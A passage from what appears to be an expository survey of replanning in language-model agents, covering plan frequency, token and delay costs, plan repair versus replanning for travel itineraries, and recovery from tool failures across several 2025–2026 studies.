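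A proper test would need to separate the effect of planning from the effect of knowing the map. Researchers could give three groups the same map for the same length of time. One group would plan a delivery round, another would learn the map without planning, and the third would memorize a plan that someone else had made. The researchers would then close enough roads to ruin the plan and ask everyone for a new route. If the planners did better than the people who had only studied the map, they would have learned something extra by making the plan. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from being "steeped in the character of the problem", as Eisenhower put it, and people could get it without planning.

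## Replanning in language-model agents

Researchers have to infer people's plans from their choices, but a language-model agent often writes its plan down. A *language model* is a neural network that continues a piece of text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a task and a list of possible actions, then runs a program that carries out each action the model chooses and adds the result to the text. The text the model reads before it writes is its *context*, and developers measure its length in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

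### A plan made of text

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe agents that keep their plan as text in the context. At each step, the model reads the task, up to 16 recent observations, its past actions and its current plan. It then writes either an action alone or a new plan followed by an action. If the model writes a new plan, the program replaces the old plan in the context with the new one.

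At C, the van's plan might read "The road to D is closed, so go to E, then D, then F." Unlike a bare list of stops, such a plan can include reasons. But the program doesn't simulate the plan or make the model follow it. The agent is committed to its plan only to the extent that the text influences what the model writes next.

Writing a new plan and reading the agent's history both take time and tokens. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the history. A model that rereads the whole history at each of 40 steps reads 410,000 tokens in total. If a planner reads it only at steps 1, 11, 21 and 31, and a simpler model carries out the plan by reading 1,000 tokens per step, the two models read 72,000 tokens in total. Services that store their calculations for unchanged text narrow the gap in computation.

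Replanning can also make the agent inconsistent. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can write two different plans for the same situation. Unlike the ideal replanner, a language model that simply writes a new plan doesn't compare it with the old one, so the new plan may be worse.

Most of these agents don't strictly replan from scratch. Paglieri and colleagues, for example, ask the model to review its previous plan before writing a new one, which is closer to a warm start.

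### Reasoning at every step, or planning first

In *ReAct* (2022), the model writes out its reasoning before each action and then reads the result. In *plan-and-execute*, the model writes a whole plan first, then the same model or a cheaper one carries out the steps, and the agent replans if a step fails. These methods resemble Run-Lookahead and Run-Lazy-Lookahead respectively, except that ReAct's reasoning may cover only the next action, and that reasoning stays in the context afterwards.

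*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ReAct for unfamiliar surroundings, where each result determines the next step, and plan-and-execute for well-defined tasks. A ReAct agent can get stuck in a loop because it has no plan beyond the next step. With plan-and-execute, an early failure can invalidate the whole plan. The guide also describes a mixture, much like Bratman's partial plans, in which the agent plans in outline and uses ReAct within each step.

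In *MobilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for route-planning agents, ReAct generally completed more tasks than plan-and-execute but used about 35% more computation by one measure.

An agent can also check its plan as it goes, as the lazy loop does. *Prefix Executability* (2026) measures the extra tokens and time this takes on airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5.4, an agent that wrote, checked and revised a plan used about 14% more tokens and took 46% longer than ReAct. It used only 3% more tokens and took 22% longer than an agent that had a plan but never checked it. With Llama 4 Maverick, checking made almost no difference to token use or time.

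How much planning helps depends heavily on the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares ReAct with a search-style planning pattern. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of tasks with ReAct and 92% with search. Extra attempts don't explain this gap, because ReAct completed only 60% of tasks even when a success in any of three attempts counted. On Mind2Web, a test of website tasks, both methods completed about 6%.

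The first plan can also be too large. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes coding agents that reread much of a project before changing two lines. Its alternative starts with the smallest plan likely to work and widens it only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this method succeeded every time and cost 85% less than the strongest method that gathered everything first, and 16% less than one that already adapted its reading to the task. The simulation assumed that every agent could make the edit once it had the right files, so it tested only how much each agent read.

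### How often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues give a formula for when a new plan is worth writing. Let c be the context, and let V(c, p) be the reward the agent can expect if it follows plan p from there. The *planning advantage* is

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)],

where E is the average over the plans that the model might write. The agent should plan if A is greater than

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

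This is close to Russell and Wefald's value of computation, with the old plan as the default. But in their theory, thinking takes time and otherwise does no harm. Here A can be negative, and C_noise stands for the harm from changing plans too often:

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, planning at every step gives a noise cost of 0.4k, and planning every four steps gives 0.1k. The formula may count some harm twice, since V should already reflect the results of adopting a poor plan. Paglieri and colleagues use it to explain the trade-off, and their agents never calculate it.

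In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The model had to plan every k steps, for several values of k. It played 100 times in each setting, without being trained on the game.

| How often the model planned | Score on Crafter | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
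| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took 69 times as many tokens as never planning and barely raised the score. Planning every four steps scored higher than planning at every step and used less than a third as many tokens.

The same model also did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency in a task where it searched for a target in a network of points and saw only the points near it. Paglieri and colleagues measured *backtracking*, how often the agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned in moderation. This looks like the robot's dithering in the corridor, except that the noise comes from the planner instead of the sensors. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so keeping a plan for a while seems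 to have reduced backtracking.

The best planning frequency varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B did steadily worse on Crafter the more often it planned. On the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan or a single plan at the start than with frequent replanning, perhaps because the task was too easy to require it. Constant planning also hurt Gemini on Crafter, partly because it sometimes confused the markers around the plan with those it had learned to put around its private reasoning. All these models are older than today's leading ones, so the best interval of four steps may not generalize.

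### Training an agent to decide

A model asked to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose when to plan.

The larger Llama model first played 1,024 games, planning every two to 12 steps. One copy of the smaller model learned to imitate the plans and actions in these games, and another learned from the same actions with the plans removed. Both copies then practised by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Two more copies went straight to reinforcement learning.

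| Training | Never writes plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The best small agent scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the best setting of the 70B model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But the small agent had an advantage, because it had trained on Crafter and the 70B model hadn't. The last row of the table is better evidence for planning, because it compares two agents of the same size with the same kind of training. Without examples to imitate, however, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

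Reinforcement learning also increased the average time the agent kept a plan from 13 steps to 23. A separate language model judged that the agent finished 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason to replace another 41%. The remaining 39% fell into neither group, so the agent was still far from replanning only when it should.

When Paglieri and colleagues penalized agents for each token of planning during training, the agents planned less and wrote shorter plans, but their scores barely changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed some of the planning into their *weights*, the numbers that a neural network learns. If so, the benefit of planning outlasted the written plans, as in the first reading of Eisenhower's remark. But any plans the agents still wrote may have contributed to their scores.

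Written plans also let people steer the agent. With plans from a person, the trained agent finished Crafter by collecting diamonds, which no agent did on its own. One successful game came after about 20 attempts.

### Thinking while the world changes

Crafter pauses while the model writes, so these scores don't reflect delay. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of delay in a simulation where a robot rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. They ran the simulation both with and without pausing it while the model thought. The fire scores below are the share of the objects' value that each agent saved.

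| Agent | Fire, with pauses | Fire, without pauses | Average delay per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 2.5 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 4.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.22 | 5.9 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 9.8 seconds |

GPT-3.5 was the weakest planner of the four models when the fire paused during planning, but it did best when the fire kept spreading. In one example, the GPT-5 agent kept changing which object to fetch and saved none. The test makes the robot stand still while it thinks, so an agent that could keep moving would lose less.

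Zheng and colleagues had a model write a list of objects to rescue in order, which the robot follows until the list is out of date. To judge this, the program calculates a *staleness score*:

S = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H.

The four parts measure the time since planning, how far the robot has moved, changes in the objects and changes in the hazard. Each λ is a weight, and changes to valuable objects count for more. The robot replans when S reaches 0.6. For example, if the weights are equal and the parts are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, S is 0.45 and the robot keeps its list. If the fire spreads and the last two parts rise to 0.9, S is 0.7 and the robot replans.

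The score takes little computation, but it doesn't check whether a change affects the plan. Time passes and the robot moves even when everything goes as expected, so a plan counts as increasingly stale although it still works. Rationale-based monitoring would avoid this because it tracks only what the plan depends on.

Across the three hazards, the robot with a list saved 40% of the value, compared with 25% for the best model that reasoned at every step. Some of that gain probably came from training, since GPT-3.5 saved 35% without a list after learning from 1,000 of GPT-5's demonstrations. Adding a second model that checked the robot's actions in the background raised the share saved to 44%.

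### Limits on replanning

The delay also tends to grow during a task, because each call to the planner includes a longer history. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring only success can hide the delay. In one navigation test, the agents completed every task, but 85.5% of their replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline.

The BRACE controller decides whether to allow each replanning call and sets a token limit and target time for it. There must first be a sign that replanning is needed, such as a failed action. At least δ steps must also have passed since the last call, and at least ω steps since the plan last changed. With δ = 5, an agent that replanned at step 10 and fails at step 12 normally has to wait until step 15. The delay prevents rapid switching between plans but also postpones some useful repairs, so BRACE can relax these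 waiting requirements after repeated failures.

To meet the token limit, a small network predicts which parts of the history matter and removes the rest, always keeping the beginning and the most recent part. In the navigation test, this cut missed deadlines to 4.7% without reducing success. In a harder test with cooperating robots, agents that never replanned and agents that replanned without limits both failed, while BRACE succeeded 80% of the time.

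Monitoring can use more calls than replanning. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares querying a model every five steps with calling it only when the robot's progress signals suggest trouble. The first method averaged 57 to 110 calls per task, depending on the robot's control model, and the second averaged 0.2 to 2. After replanning, the robots completed 34% to 61% of the tasks where they had run into trouble.

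### Revising a trip

When a plan needs to change, the agent has to choose between repairing it and starting over. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of revising travel plans after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. They tested these on 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of them unsolvable, and 200 solvable cases with two or three simultaneous disruptions.

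In the replanning method, a language model turns the traveller's request into a list of requirements, and a solver program looks for a trip that meets them. This method does not use the old itinerary. The repair method is IPyHOPPER, which replaces branches of a hierarchical plan and uses no language model. In the third method, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. Success includes recognizing that a case has no solution, and the number of edits is averaged over successful revisions.

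| | Replanning | IPyHOPPER | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One disruption** | | | |
| Success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Edits | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tokens | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Average time | 5.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 14.2 seconds |
| **Two or three disruptions** | | | |
| Success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Edits | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tokens | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |
| Average time | 6.5 seconds | 20.2 seconds | 31.6 seconds |

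With one disruption, replanning and IPyHOPPER differed by one case out of 500. IPyHOPPER kept 93% of the original arrangements, compared with 65% for replanning, so a traveller would have good reason to prefer IPyHOPPER.

With several disruptions, replanning solved eight more cases than IPyHOPPER, which ran out of time on 12. Those 12 cases took 300 seconds each and account for most of IPyHOPPER's average time. Half of all its cases took 2.3 seconds or less. Replanning's lead also depended on using Gemini to read the requests. Replanning succeeded in 85.5% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 84.0% with Qwen 3.8 Flash, both lower than IPyHOPPER's success rate.

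The editing method used about 17 times as many tokens as replanning, even though it changed only one item and replanning changed six or seven. So for language-model agents, repairing a plan doesn't necessarily take less computation than replanning.

Yuan and colleagues warn that the three methods also differed in the options they could consider, the feedback they received and the limits on their computation. The results therefore can't show whether repair or replanning is better in general. The disruptions were artificial, and each combination of disruptions used different trips. The solver also had no reason to prefer the old bookings, so some of its changes may have been arbitrary. A solver that minimized changes might have kept more of the old bookings while still considering the whole trip.

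### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent whose plan fails may learn something that the plan lacked. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this with 104 tasks on live websites. The agent, which used GPT-5 nano, broke each task into subgoals. After repeated failure on a subgoal, it could replan once. It first decided whether the old plan was worth saving, then either continued from the last completed subgoal or wrote a new plan.

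Replanning increased the shares of subgoals and tasks completed, but it moved the plans further from those based on experts' notes. The share of expert steps with an exact match in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% before replanning to 56.1% afterwards. When the agent wrote its plans in a formal planning language, the share fell from 67.7% to 59.0%.

One explanation is that the agent had learned how the website worked, so a plan less like a human's suited it better. The rise in completed tasks is stronger evidence for this than the rise in completed subgoals, which is weak on its own because the agent might have set itself easier subgoals. But even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right buttons and links. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was worst at finding them, gained little from replanning.

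The agent also has to notice that something has gone wrong. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required software tools, such as a currency converter, and made some of the tools fail. An *explicit* failure returned an error message, while an *implicit* one returned a wrong answer in the right format, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some failures went away if the agent tried again. For others, the agent had to use another tool, or give up if there was none.

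Without failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks. With temporary explicit failures it completed 49%, and with temporary implicit ones 6%. A warning that tools might fail raised these figures to 76% and 28%. Across all nine models, with the warning, the average recovery rates were:

| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit | 28% | 18% |

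Replanning more often wouldn't by itself fix an implicit failure. If a traffic service wrongly reports that the road from C to D is open, Run-Lookahead will keep planning to use it unless the agent treats the report as unreliable. With explicit permanent failures, the agent has already identified what failed, but the low recovery rate suggests that finding another way is also hard.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in tasks completed without failures but a five-point rise in recovery. This sample is too small to settle how size affects recovery, since the models come from several developers and also differ in their training.

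### Whether better planners have changed the balance

Tewari predicts that as language models get cheaper, agents will revise their plans after nearly every disturbance unless designers penalize each change. The travel results partly fit this prediction. Replanning took five seconds and about 1,400 tokens, so repair could save little computation, and its main advantage was that it preserved bookings.

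Lower token prices don't remove the other drawbacks of replanning. In the fire simulation, newer models planned better, but delay hurt their results more. In Crafter, nobody else relied on the agent's plans and the scoring didn't penalize token use, but planning constantly still did worse than planning every four steps.

Better planners should reduce that last problem. In Paglieri and colleagues' formula, the noise cost falls to zero as the quality of the plans approaches 1, which favours planning more often. But a better model may also need written plans less, as Gemini did on the network task, and so have less reason to plan often. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes the related point that models trained for long reasoning already do internally part of what separate planning methods add. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

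In *Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, plans at most four times per task, while a faster model chooses every action. In a household task with a limit of 50 actions, the planner can run after actions 8, 18, 29 and 39. Each time, it describes a goal state, such as holding a watch that belongs in the safe, and the agent keeps that goal until the planner runs again.

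The fast model gives each action a probability under three conditions. π₀ uses only the current observation, π_h adds recent history, and π_p adds the planner's aim to the observation instead. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

π_h × (π_p / π₀)^w.

The number w controls how strongly the plan can override recent experience. Suppose history gives action A a probability of 0.6 and action B 0.3, while the aim makes A half as likely as before and B 1.5 times as likely. With w = 0.5, A scores 0.42 and B 0.37, so the agent chooses A. With w = 2, A scores 0.15 and B 0.68, so it follows the plan and chooses B.

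Huang and colleagues tested two fast models on three games. With history but no plan, the models succeeded in 27.7% of tasks on average. Putting the planner's aim in the same prompt as the history raised this to 36.1%, and the formula with w = 2 raised it to 37.5%. So a few plans from a current model helped, and most of the gain came without the formula.

This comparison doesn't show whether making four plans is better than making one or 40. Researchers could find out by repeating the Crafter test with current models and varying how often the models plan. They would have to count private reasoning as well as written plans, since a model that reasons before every action may be replanning even when its written plan stays the same.
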